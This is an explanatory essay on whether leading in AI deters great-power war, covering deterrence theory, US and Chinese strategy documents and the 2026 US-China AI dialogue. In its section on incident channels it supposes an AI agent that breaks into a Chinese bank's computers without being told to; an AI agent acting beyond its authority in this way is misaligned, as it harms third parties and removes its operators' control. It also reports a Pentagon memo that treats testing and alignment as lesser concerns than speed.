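# Technology competition as deterrence: the case for and against putting AI at the centre of great-power strategy

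## What deterrence means and how technology became part of it

Technology competition as deterrence is the idea that a state can help prevent war between great powers by staying ahead of its rivals in a few important technologies. Today those technologies are mostly computing and artificial intelligence (AI), and the rivals are mostly the United States and China. The US National Security Strategy of 2025 describes American economic and technological pre-eminence as the surest long-term way to deter a large war. Critics argue that racing for the lead makes war more likely, or that it diverts money and attention from things that would do more to keep a country safe.

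Much of the vocabulary of deterrence comes from the 1950s and 1960s, when American strategists were trying to work out what nuclear weapons were for. They used the word to mean persuading an opponent not to act by making them expect to lose more than they would gain, so deterrence depends on what the opponent believes. In work that led to his *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), the political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished deterrence, which works on what an enemy intends to do, from defence, which reduces what an enemy is able to do. A minefield can do both, but it only deters an invader who knows about the mines.

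### The arithmetic of an attack

Suppose a government is considering an attack and values victory at 100 units. It puts its chance of success at 60 per cent and expects losses worth 40 whether it wins or is defeated. On average, attacking yields 0.6 × 100 − 40 = 20 and doing nothing yields 0, so the government expects to be better off if it attacks.

The defender can lower the attacker's 60 per cent chance of success. If new coastal missiles cut it to 30 per cent, the sum becomes 0.3 × 100 − 40 = −10, and the attacker expects to lose more than it gains. (It would break even at 40 per cent.) This is deterrence by denial, which means making the act unlikely to succeed. The defender can also leave the chance of success alone and raise the attacker's expected cost. If the attacker expects bombing or sanctions to raise that cost from 40 to 70, the sum is again negative, at 60 − 70 = −10. This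 is deterrence by punishment, which means threatening harm in return for the act, even if the act succeeds.

Denial and punishment fail in different ways, as Yamashita explains in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*. An attacker will usually believe a threat of denial, because armies fight off invasions anyway, but the damage it threatens is fairly modest and easy to estimate. Punishment can do enormous damage, but the attacker has good reason to doubt it will come, since a state that retaliates with nuclear weapons invites the same in return. An attacker who gives the extra punishment of 30 only an even chance of happening will count it as 15, which still leaves a profit of 5 (60 − 40 − 15).

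Alexander George, another Cold War theorist, put the trade-off into a rough formula, which Yamashita reproduces. Deterrence is likely to hold when

p(C + R) > (1 − p)B

where p is the probability of retaliation as the attacker sees it, C the cost of attacking, R the damage from retaliation and B the benefit of the attack. Take a prize of 100. If cost and damage together come to 300, the attacker has to put the chance of retaliation above 25 per cent before it holds back. If they come to 900, anything above 10 per cent will do. So a threat that hardly anyone believes can still deter, provided it is terrible enough, which was more or less the case for relying on nuclear weapons. The formula is crude. It treats retaliation and gain as alternatives, though an attacker might suffer the one and keep the other, and it runs on numbers that no government actually has.

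For conventional war, the political scientist John Mearsheimer offered a more practical test, which is whether the attacker can see a way to win quickly and with few losses. Mazarr, Chan and colleagues (2018) take up this test in *What Deters and Why*, their study for the US Army. An army is hard to deter when it expects a blitzkrieg to work, and usually holds back when it expects a long war of attrition. A technological lead fits most naturally into this test, because better sensors, missiles or software might spoil the attacker's plan for a quick win.

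### What a threat needs in order to work

A deterrent threat needs capability, meaning that the defender can do what it threatens, and credibility, meaning that the opponent believes it can and will. The defender must also communicate the threat. RAND's *Deterrence*, a history of the think tank's Cold War research, partly attributes the failure to prevent both the Korean War and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait to vague American statements about what the United States would defend. Mazarr and colleagues studied 39 cases since 1945 in which the United States tried to deter an attack on another country (extended deterrence). They found no failure in which Washington had been entirely clear about its interests and intentions. That finding is less solid than it sounds, because clarity is easier to judge once the outcome is known. The economist Thomas Schelling also argued that some uncertainty helps,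 because an opponent may fear that a crisis will get out of control even when it doubts that anyone would choose to escalate.

Assurance, the promise that an opponent who complies will not be harmed anyway, is the condition governments most easily forget. Schelling makes it part of the definition of coercion in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. Unlike taking something by brute force, coercion gives the victim a choice, so the pain has to depend on what the victim does.

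In the worked example, the attack is worth −10 after the defender's missiles arrive, so the attacker stays at home, which is worth 0. Now suppose the attacker becomes convinced that staying at home is worth −30, because the defender is growing stronger and will use its strength. Attacking is now the better option, even though the missiles have made it less attractive than it was. Strategists call this a preventive attack, which is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, when there is no imminent threat.

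Mazarr and colleagues conclude that desperation causes aggression more often than opportunism does. They cite the Soviet leaders who invaded Afghanistan in 1979 mainly because they feared what would happen if they did not. This conclusion is consistent with psychology experiments, cited by RAND, in which people avoid risk when they stand to gain and accept it when they face a loss.

Schelling also used the word "compellence" for threats meant to make an opponent do something or stop what it is already doing. In *The Art of Commitment*, he explains why this is harder than deterrence. To deter, a state can lay a minefield and wait, indefinitely if necessary. To compel, it has to start something painful, set a deadline, say how much compliance is enough, and convince the other side that the demands will end there. One of his examples resembles today's controls on chip exports. In June 1945,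 French troops held part of northern Italy against their allies' wishes and threatened to resist removal. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until the troops left. They withdrew because the French depended completely on those supplies.

Schelling adds that telling a rival to stop a programme already under way is much like compellence, even when the state making the threat thinks of it as deterrence. This is relevant to proposals such as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states threaten to disable a rival's bid for AI dominance.

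### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, one state's steps to protect itself make others less safe and provoke a response. A state may build up its forces only for defence, but a rival cannot be sure of its intentions and arms too. The first state then takes the rival's build-up as proof that it was right to worry. The opposite condition is strategic stability, in which no major power has a strong reason to strike first or engage in an arms race.

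The dilemma leaves policymakers with two explanations of how wars start. *Grand strategy* (McCallion, 2025), written for a think tank that wants the United States to reduce its commitments abroad, describes both, following the political scientist Robert Jervis. In the deterrence model, war starts because the defender looks weak, as Britain and France did to Hitler. In the spiral model, states that mostly want security frighten one another into war, as in 1914. Firmness helps prevent the first kind of war but makes the second more likely, and a government rarely knows which situation it is in until afterwards.

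Jervis (1978) argues in *Cooperation under the security dilemma* that the dilemma eases when defence has the advantage over attack and when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. Technology affects both conditions. A fortress is plainly defensive because it cannot advance into another country's territory. Defensive and offensive uses of AI are harder to tell apart, at least from the outside, because a large data centre looks much the same whether it is running a hospital's software or finding vulnerabilities in its owner's networks or someone else's.

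### From nuclear weapons to chips

The United States began to rely on technology for deterrence in the 1950s because Soviet ground forces in Europe far outnumbered those of NATO, the Western alliance. The Eisenhower administration chose to make up the difference with nuclear weapons instead of matching the Soviet Union division for division. Pentagon officials later named this the first offset strategy, because technology offset the Soviet advantage in numbers. It was deterrence by punishment, and it lost much of its credibility once Soviet missiles could reach American cities, because it was doubtful that a president would sacrifice Washington to defend Berlin. RAND's analysts spent much of the next two decades trying to restore that credibility, partly by developing more options between doing nothing and all-out nuclear war.

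In the late 1970s Harold Brown, the US defence secretary, and William Perry, his head of research, backed precision-guided weapons, stealth aircraft and sensors that could find Soviet armour well behind the front. This second offset aimed at denial, which meant convincing Soviet planners that an invasion would fail even if nobody used a nuclear weapon. By the 2010s China and Russia had precision weapons of their own. In 2014 Chuck Hagel, then defence secretary, called for a third offset, and his deputy, Robert Work, built it around autonomous systems, AI, and teams of people and machines.

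Deterrence was meanwhile expanding beyond land, sea and air. RAND analysts set a demanding standard for "cross-domain deterrence", which required that an opponent see no reason to start or escalate a conflict in any domain, including space and cyberspace.

AI fitted this tradition awkwardly because it is a general-purpose technology as well as a weapon, and its value comes from spreading across many sectors. TRENDS Research & Advisory's *The AI Technology Race and Great Power Rivalry* compares it with electricity and semiconductors, which changed economies and armies together. It also cites the political scientist Michael Horowitz's point that adoption often matters as much as the technology itself. An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute discusses research by Jeffrey Ding, who has found that such technologies can take decades to spread and that a state's ability to absorb them often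 matters more than inventing them first. On that view, a country could have the best AI models for years and gain less from them than a rival that used slightly worse ones widely.

AI also depends on a long supply chain, which policymakers call the technology stack. The bottom layer is materials, such as the metal gallium. The next layers are the tools that make chips, the chips, and the data centres and energy that turn chips into compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Models run on the compute, and applications are built on the models. Some parts of the stack are chokepoints, where there are so few suppliers that they can cut others off. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing circuits, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the majority of the most advanced chips, and China produces nearly all of the world's primary gallium.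 "Leading in AI" can therefore mean several things, and a state may lead in one layer while depending on its rival in another.

In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as chair and Work as vice-chair. In its final report, in March 2021, the commission warned that the United States was not ready to defend itself or to compete in the AI era, and urged the country to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips. Schmidt then set up a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project. The project's *Economy Interim Panel Report* (2022) lists him as chair and Work as a member of its board of advisers, so people as well as ideas connect the third offset to these later efforts.

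On 16 September 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, spoke at the Special Competitive Studies Project's summit. He said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale" and tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead. That was no longer enough, and in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies Project*). He also concluded from the restrictions on Russia after its invasion of Ukraine that export controls could impose costs on adversaries and, over time, degrade their forces, as well as keep technology out of the wrong hands. Two weeks later, in a discussion at Brookings (2022), the White House official Tarun Chhabra presented the speech as the administration's overall approach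 to technology competition.

Sullivan's prepared text does not use the word "deterrence", and the idea may not fit his policy well. The first two offsets were meant to deter a specific act, a Soviet attack on Western Europe, and a Soviet leader who gave up on that attack could expect to be left alone. A policy of keeping the largest possible lead is not aimed at any such act. The sliding scale allowed a rival to advance as long as the gap stayed open, but under the new rule any advance is a problem, and nothing the rival does ends the pressure. Degrading an enemy's forces is closer to what Schelling called brute force. Imposing costs can be coercion, but only if the other side knows what would make the costs stop.

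Sullivan might reply that assurance was the job of diplomacy. On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution he later summed up the Biden approach as "compete like hell" while managing the competition intensively so that it did not become conflict. That is at least an answer to the security dilemma, but it gives diplomats the difficult task of reassuring a rival about a lead that their own government is widening as fast as it can.

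### Three claims

Arguments for putting AI at the centre of strategy tend to conflate three claims. The power claim is that AI largely decides national power. Vladimir Putin put this bluntly when he said that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. The deterrence claim is that a lead in AI deters rivals. The policy claim is that a state is safer if it builds its policy on keeping that lead.

The power claim could be true even if the deterrence claim is false, because deterrence depends on what an opponent can see, and AI capabilities are hard to see. According to the Modern War Institute essay, when the Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, British and American aircraft collected the fallout on paper filters, but some officials in Washington still refused to believe the test had happened. There is no comparable way to detect a rival's best AI model. A lead that the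 other side cannot observe or does not believe in will not restrain it, however much that lead would matter in a war. Too strong a belief in the lead may be worse, since it gives the side that is behind a reason to act before the gap grows.

The deterrence claim could be true even if the policy claim is false. Suppose, for illustration, that a large lead halves the yearly chance of a deliberate attack from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, but the race to keep that lead raises the chance of war through accident, panic or preventive attack from 1 per cent to 3 per cent. The lead would deter attacks, but the total risk would rise from about 3 per cent to about 4 per cent. The policy could also fail if spending the same money on munitions, shipyards or cyber defence would have made the country safer. Equally, the policy claim could be true even if the deterrence claim is false, because a government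 might have other good reasons to want an AI lead, such as economic growth.

The claims need different evidence. For the power claim, economic history and data on trade and compute can show whether earlier technology leads lasted, who gained from them, and whether export controls hold a rival back. Budgets and domestic law also matter for the policy claim, because they show what a government gives up to race. Official strategies help establish what governments believe, or would like others to believe, but they cannot show whether the belief is right.

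The deterrence claim is the hardest to test because its successes are wars that did not happen. Mazarr and colleagues warn that even long afterwards it is often impossible to know why a state did not attack, or whether it ever meant to. Researchers therefore rely on indirect methods. Formal models can show which assumptions make racing or restraint the better choice, but not whether those assumptions are true. War games record how people, and lately AI models, act in invented crises, but the players do not face the consequences of a real war.

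## What governments have written and agreed

The most official statement of the deterrence claim is in the White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025), where the Trump administration calls long-term economic and technological pre-eminence "the surest way to deter and prevent a large-scale military conflict". Officials reprinted the line on its own in a science and technology strategy nine months later.

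The administration gives no argument for its claim about pre-eminence at the point where it makes it. The next sentence calls a favourable conventional military balance "an essential component" of strategic competition, and the text then turns to Taiwan. The White House wants to deter a war there, "ideally by preserving military overmatch", with forces that can deny aggression anywhere in the First Island Chain, which runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines. This is ordinary deterrence by denial, and it depends on ships, missiles, bases and allies who spend more on defence. The administration plans to rely on having the stronger military for now and on pre-eminence in the long term.

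A passage three pages earlier comes closer to an argument. It says that strong deterrence leaves room for sensible economic policy, which produces the money to sustain deterrence. The administration hopes the American economy will grow from $30 trillion in 2025 to $40 trillion in the 2030s. If the armed forces received 3 per cent of GDP (a figure chosen only for illustration), that growth would add $300 billion a year to their budget. On this account, technology prevents war by making the country rich enough to buy forces, and any industry that earned as much would have the same effect. China can buy forces too, so the effect depends on how fast the American economy grows compared with China's.

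AI has a fairly modest place in the White House's stated priorities. The White House wants American technology and standards to "drive the world forward", particularly in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. It also lists AI among the technologies that "will decide the future of military power", which states the power claim as fact. But it names industrial strength as the highest priority of national economic policy. It also worries that drones and missiles cost far less than the systems that shoot them down, a gap that better AI models would not close by themselves.

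The strategy is weakest on assurance. Its general principle is that "strength is the best deterrent", and its explanation, that countries sufficiently deterred from threatening American interests will not do so, is true by definition. In the strategy's more reassuring passages, the administration rejects global domination as an American goal, does not support unilateral changes to the status quo in the Taiwan Strait, and wants a "genuinely mutually advantageous" economic relationship with Beijing. But it also wants a missile shield over the United States and a world in which no adversary can "hold America at risk". China's nuclear deterrent works by holding America at risk, so a Chinese planner who took this aim literally would have to assume that the United States meant to take the deterrent away.

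### Race talk at the Pentagon

The National Defense Strategy of January 2026, which turns the White House's goals into military priorities, does not put AI at the centre either. Its four lines of effort are defending the homeland, deterring China in the Indo-Pacific, getting allies to carry more of the burden, and rebuilding the arms industry.

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads what the administration now calls the Department of War, signed a six-page memorandum on AI strategy. He describes military AI as a race five times, once as an "arms race", and concludes that "speed wins" (Department of War, 2026). Commanders are to have the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute, and Hegseth lists testing and certification among the policies that cause delays. He tells staff that moving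 too slowly is a bigger danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that do things their users did not want.

The memo mentions deterrence once. Project Grant, one of seven flagship projects, is supposed to move deterrence from "static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results". The memo does not explain this phrase, name China, or say which act the pressure should prevent. If it means pressure that a state keeps up and adjusts until the other side reacts, it sounds more like what Schelling called compellence than deterrence.

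Hegseth wrote the memo to speed up a large bureaucracy, so it is unsurprising that it contains no theory of deterrence. Much of it is about adoption, including a plan to give three million staff access to leading models. That fits research by Horowitz, Ding and others, in which spreading a technology matters more than inventing it first. But the memo is public, so Chinese officers can read that their rival plans to field new AI quickly, treats caution as the greater danger, and wants to weigh risks "as if we were at war".

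### A more careful strategy in August

The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) is worded differently from the earlier documents, probably because different people wrote it. The White House science office produced it under a 2022 law that requires one after each national security strategy. It seeks "clear technological superiority" under the sea and in space, but only a "competitive advantage" in military AI, which is a weaker goal than the Pentagon's "dominance". The difference may only reflect drafting habits, but it may be deliberate, since the science office could have copied the earlier wording.

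This strategy also makes the clearest official link between technology and deterrence theory. It argues that "technological resilience" contributes to deterrence by denial, because an attacker who cannot do much damage has less to gain. Its main method is redundancy, modelled on the American nuclear force, which an enemy could destroy only by finding submarines, hitting dispersed missiles and catching bombers at the same time.

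The attacker in the earlier example has a 60 per cent chance of winning a prize worth 100, at a cost of 40, so it expects to come out 20 ahead. If it has to disable three separate systems, with a 60 per cent chance against each and no weakness common to all of them, its chance of success falls to 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 per cent. The attack is then worth roughly 22 − 40 = −18. But if all three systems run on the same flawed software, finding one flaw may let the attacker disable them all, and its chance of success goes most of the way back to 60 per cent. This is a reason for caution about putting the same few commercial AI models into everything.

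Redundancy does not require a lead over anyone. A spare power grid does not threaten other countries, so this kind of deterrence largely avoids the security dilemma. But the paper also counts it as part of resilience that a rival's advances should be "very unlikely to upset" America's ability to protect its vital interests. It concludes that, to avoid being caught by surprise, the United States must lead in technologies whose consequences are still uncertain. Its first example is AI, where artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, could bring "fundamentally new opportunities and threats". China could seek a lead for the same reason, and the two countries cannot both be ahead.

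Elsewhere the White House warns against contests in which a capable adversary can counter American moves with less effort, because the adversary can then drain American resources. It does not apply this warning to AI, though AI is an obvious candidate. If an American company spends $10 billion to get six months ahead and a Chinese company can close the gap for $1 billion, the leader bears most of the cost of the race. Whether the real ratio is close to that depends partly on export controls.

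The authors would prefer the United States to impose costs on its rivals instead. They suggest that advanced American strike weapons, alongside many cheaper ones, could push rivals to spend on air and missile defence rather than on more threatening offensive systems. This might work, but it assumes that a government worried about American missiles will buy interceptors rather than more missiles of its own, which conflicts with the spiral model of war.

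They also accept that "cooperative mutual restraint" can sometimes deny a competitor an advantage and save money. Their examples are the bans on biological and chemical weapons and on weapons of mass destruction in outer space. AI is not among these examples, but agencies are to keep assessing where restraint would serve American interests. The biological weapons ban is a discouraging precedent, because the Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then ran a huge secret weapons programme.

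### What Chinese leaders and officers write

Chinese leaders also describe technology as a contest between great powers, but they say more about avoiding dependence on other countries than about deterring them. In May 2018 Xi Jinping told China's scientific academies that the country could not get core technologies by buying or begging for them. An American export ban had just brought the Chinese telecoms company ZTE close to collapse. In 2021 he told the academies that scientific and technological innovation was the main battlefield of international strategic rivalry, and he used similar words about high technology at a national science conference in June 2024.

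The five-year plan that China's legislature adopted in March 2026 takes the same approach. In its recommendations for the plan, the Communist Party's Central Committee called for extraordinary measures to achieve breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, basic software and a few other fields, and for the use of AI throughout the economy. It also called on the armed forces to speed up what Chinese officers call "intelligentization".

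"Intelligentized" warfare refers to the stage after mechanized and computer-networked war. AI would help commanders decide faster than their opponents, and large numbers of unmanned systems would do much of the fighting. China's 2019 defence white paper described such warfare as approaching. In his report to the 2022 party congress, Xi called for a strong system of strategic deterrence and, in the same passage, for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces. So Beijing, too, pairs AI with deterrence without explaining how one produces the other. The connection is harder to interpret because Chinese military texts use *weishe*, the Chinese term for deterrence, to mean compelling an opponent as well as dissuading one.

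China's diplomats have taken a softer position. In a paper on military AI submitted to a United Nations weapons conference in December 2021, they urged countries, especially major ones, not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI, because this could lead to miscalculation and upset the strategic balance. This is the security dilemma argument, and it may be sincere. It was also convenient, because a country that believes it is behind gives up little by asking all countries not to seek a large lead.

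Observers disagree about whether the Chinese government is racing to build AGI. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Jacob Helberg, one of its commissioners, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University have described state-backed Chinese research that pursues AGI by routes other than large language models. The founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek has also said that AGI is his goal.

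In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published an "AI Plus" plan that calls for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. These targets suit a government that sees AI as a general-purpose technology, and they include no date for AGI. Beijing could pursue AGI as well, and would have reasons to keep quiet about it, but the public evidence for a national plan to spread AI is much stronger than the evidence for a national dash to AGI. If that reading is right, an American lead in the most advanced models may impress Chinese leaders less than Washington expects, and American talk of a race could persuade them to enter one.

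### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

American and Chinese officials held a dialogue on AI in May 2024, under President Biden, and then none for more than two years. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, called that gap remarkable given the pace of the technology. When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to restart the dialogue, according to a foreign ministry spokesman cited by China's state news agency, Xinhua, in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The following month the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation, as Tian reported in *World does not want 'AI Iron Curtain', China's Communist Party mouthpiece says*.

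The May summit also produced the phrase "constructive relationship of strategic stability", which uses "strategic stability" more loosely than deterrence theory does. According to Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026), China applies it to politics and economics as much as to the military balance. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts and found that Washington promoted deals while Beijing promoted a doctrine. She called the result a "mutually useful ambiguity". That description is fair, but the ambiguity would be less useful if the two sides discovered in a crisis that they had promised each other different things.

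Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two countries' trade negotiators had already discussed AI, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At the summit, the leaders established a regular AI dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Chinese and American armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

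The two governments' official accounts agree on substance but differ in wording. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, in which the new body is called the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The US government has used "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI since September, so the title does not mean the talks are about machines far cleverer than people. The White House also reported that Xi had agreed to use the term. China's list uses "AI" throughout. It schedules the next exchange "in November 2026", while the American text has "by November 2026".

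A channel for "SI incidents" could be read as covering every chatbot failure or only the behaviour of the most powerful systems. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government had announced by mid-November who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

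On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said he expected the dialogue to include sharing methods for testing advanced models, along with the direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But in September Trump had told reporters that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

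Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi urged the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but does not mention a military agreement. Neither account describes a separate session of the AI dialogue between officials, so it is unclear whether the November exchange went beyond the leaders' own conversation. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

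Bessent's version is also vague. He first said "any military decisions", then narrowed it to "major military actions", which could exclude most of what drones and cyber tools do in a war. He also did not define involvement. One of the Pentagon's flagship projects is developing AI agents for everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to hitting it. An officer who approved a plan written by software, based on intelligence sorted by software, would presumably count as an involved human. More than a week after the summit, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

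In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the affirmation. This earlier commitment covers much less than Bessent's, but it is more precise because it is clear what counts as a decision to use nuclear weapons.

### Confidence-building and arms control

Dialogues and incident channels are confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that reduce the risk of misreading a rival. Arms control limits what a state may build, deploy or do, and usually gives the other side some way to check. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union could each have only two missile-defence sites, and could use satellites to check the other side for extra ones. Nothing Trump and Xi agreed in 2026 limits the size of a data centre, the power of a model or the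 number of autonomous weapons. As the Washington summit closed, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) observed in *Before the first AI crisis* that it had produced no formal AI agreement.

The understanding on military decisions comes closest to arms control, since it would restrict how the two armed forces use AI. But it has no published text and no means of verification. Verification would be difficult even if both sides acted in good faith, because satellites cannot detect a person's place in a chain of command, and a state could remove that person in wartime by changing software.

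An incident channel could still do some good. Suppose an AI agent running on an American company's servers breaks into a Chinese bank's computers without being told to. Chinese officials must decide within hours whether this is an accident, a crime or the start of an attack. A call from Washington would give them an innocent explanation before they settled on a worse one. But a government that had ordered the attack would make the same call. Chinese officials would have reason to believe it only if it came with evidence, or if the two sides had already built some trust by exchanging honest warnings about smaller incidents. It therefore helps to hold routine meetings before a serious incident occurs.

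A call between governments also works only if the other side answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The planned military memorandum is meant to address such problems. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports analysts' view that the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating, even though the September summit brought no major breakthrough.

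These measures can help convince Beijing that a particular incident was an accident, but none of them provides assurance about what the United States would do with a decisive lead. A policy of technological pre-eminence lacks that assurance too. Bessent insisted that the agreement on human involvement had nothing to do with competition, and in the same interview called an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks. In Snyder's terms, that is defence rather than deterrence. The Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on advanced chips for China three days before the leaders met, and Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over chips and export controls were still unresolved afterwards.

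A treaty on AI looks unlikely for now. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump spoke in Shenzhen against global rules that might constrain the technology. Xi risks little by calling for coordination while Trump is refusing it, so Xi's calls are weak evidence of what China would sign.

### What the documents cannot show

Governments write official strategies for several audiences, and officials rarely believe every sentence equally. Hegseth was writing to his own department, and the White House science office was meeting a legal deadline. A president who calls technology the surest way to prevent war may be stating a theory, or he may be giving Congress and the technology industry a reason to support things he already wanted. It is even harder to judge what Chinese leaders believe from their texts, because party editors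 decide which speeches to publish and when, and outsiders seldom see the earlier arguments.

The documents are also a poor guide to spending. Hegseth promised "substantial resources" for computing without giving a figure, and put some of his initiatives in classified annexes. The August strategy leaves funding to later talks with Congress. A government that mentions AI on every page may still spend far more on ships, so budgets are a better test of its priorities, though not a complete one.

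Judging whether China was deterred would require records of what losses Xi and his generals expected from an attack on Taiwan, and whether they took American chips or models into account. No such records are public, and they may not be for decades. The White House has also made its claim about "the long term", so a few peaceful years would do little to confirm it. Even after a war over Taiwan, the White House could reply that the American lead had not been large enough.

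## How deterrence theory has been extended to chips, models and alliances

The White House has not explained how a lead in AI would deter anyone, but strategists outside government have tried, sometimes with very broad claims. The London-based Council on Geostrategy's *AI power and British strategy* predicts that deterrence will depend on a country's computing power as much as on its weapons. This prediction is hard to judge without knowing which opponent the computing power should deter, and from doing what.

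Other arguments are more specific. AI might make an army harder to beat. A state might withhold chips from a rival. Trade might make war too expensive for both sides. Or a state might export so much of its technology that other countries stay on its side. These ideas work in different ways, and one can undermine another.

### AI on the battlefield

The military argument stays closest to traditional deterrence. It relies on denial to deter a government that is considering an invasion, such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. AI can sort satellite images quickly enough to spot an invasion fleet while it is still loading, help commanders decide what to hit first, and steer drones after jamming has cut them off from their operators. An invader who expects to lose much of its fleet in the first few days cannot count on the quick victory with few losses that Mearsheimer thought attackers seek.

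The Columbia University scholar Erica Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, doubts that military AI has any single effect on deterrence, because armies build it into sensors, weapons, planning and cyber operations, and each use raises different problems. She accepts that it could help, since autonomous weapons and faster decisions can make a threat more believable, and better intelligence can stop a government from misjudging its opponent. But nobody is sure what military AI will be able to do in a few years, engineers cannot fully explain why a model produces a given answer, and companies keep much of the technology secret. An opponent therefore has trouble judging the capabilities it faces.

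Lonergan points out that opacity and secrecy make it especially difficult to signal AI capabilities by demonstrating them. A government can parade a new missile without revealing how to stop it, but demonstrating software can show an adversary how to defeat it. If the US Navy showed that a program could find Chinese submarines from a particular pattern of noise, Chinese engineers would try to change the noise.

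The attacker in the earlier example values victory at 100, expects losses of 40 and puts its chance of success at 60 per cent. Suppose the defender's AI would in fact cut that chance to 30 per cent, making an attack worth −10. If the attacker thinks there is only an even chance that the AI works, it will put its chance of success at 45 per cent, expect to gain 5, and attack. It will hold back only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the AI works. A demonstration could convince it, but if the demonstration also helps the attacker find a countermeasure that raises its chance of success to 50 per cent, the attack is worth 10 and the defender would have done better to keep the AI hidden. Game theorists have studied in more detail the choice between revealing and hiding a weapon.

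Codebreaking would raise the same problem. Suppose a state's AI found a weakness in the cryptography that protects a rival's networks. Announcing the discovery, even without naming the algorithm or revealing the method, would give the rival a reason to replace its older cryptography. If the state hoped to exploit the weakness in a war, it would lose part of that advantage.

A government can partly avoid this problem by showing what a system does while hiding how it works, for example by letting foreign observers watch a swarm of drones sink an old ship. But rivals know that such tests are easy to rig. Using the system in a real war is more convincing, though it also lets future enemies study it.

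Lonergan also worries about assurance. If commanders have handed decisions to software, or if retaliation comes too fast for anyone to call off, an opponent cannot be confident that backing down will spare it. Doubt about whether people can still stop the system may be enough to undermine that confidence. The understanding Bessent described, that humans stay involved in military decisions, would therefore help deterrence as well as safety if Beijing believed it.

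Denial probably depends less on having the best AI than on having enough of it in service. Ten thousand drones running last year's software might do more to stop an invasion than five hundred running this year's. AI can also help the invader. Edward Geist, whom Lonergan cites, expects it to make military deception more effective, which would help a defender hide its missile launchers and equally help a government disguise an invasion as an exercise.

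### Deterring attacks on AI systems

A state can also use deterrence to protect its AI. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes a national strategy to deter foreign governments from theft, sabotage or coercion aimed at American AI. Washington would commit to responses such as economic sanctions if another state stole a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or attacked a data centre. Officials would follow a detailed, largely classified policy, and the government would issue a shorter, deliberately less specific public statement to warn rivals.

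This is ordinary deterrence by punishment, and it identifies the opponent, the act and the response more clearly than the White House does. The vague public statement avoids telling thieves exactly how much they can get away with, but it is risky because clarity tended to work better in the cases that Mazarr and colleagues studied. Theft of a model is also hard to prove, or even to notice, because the victim still has its own copy.

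Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, is even harder to classify. *Sharper* (2026), a newsletter from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, presents it as one way Chinese developers make up for a shortage of chips. A vague warning could lead Beijing to misjudge whether Washington counts distillation as theft.

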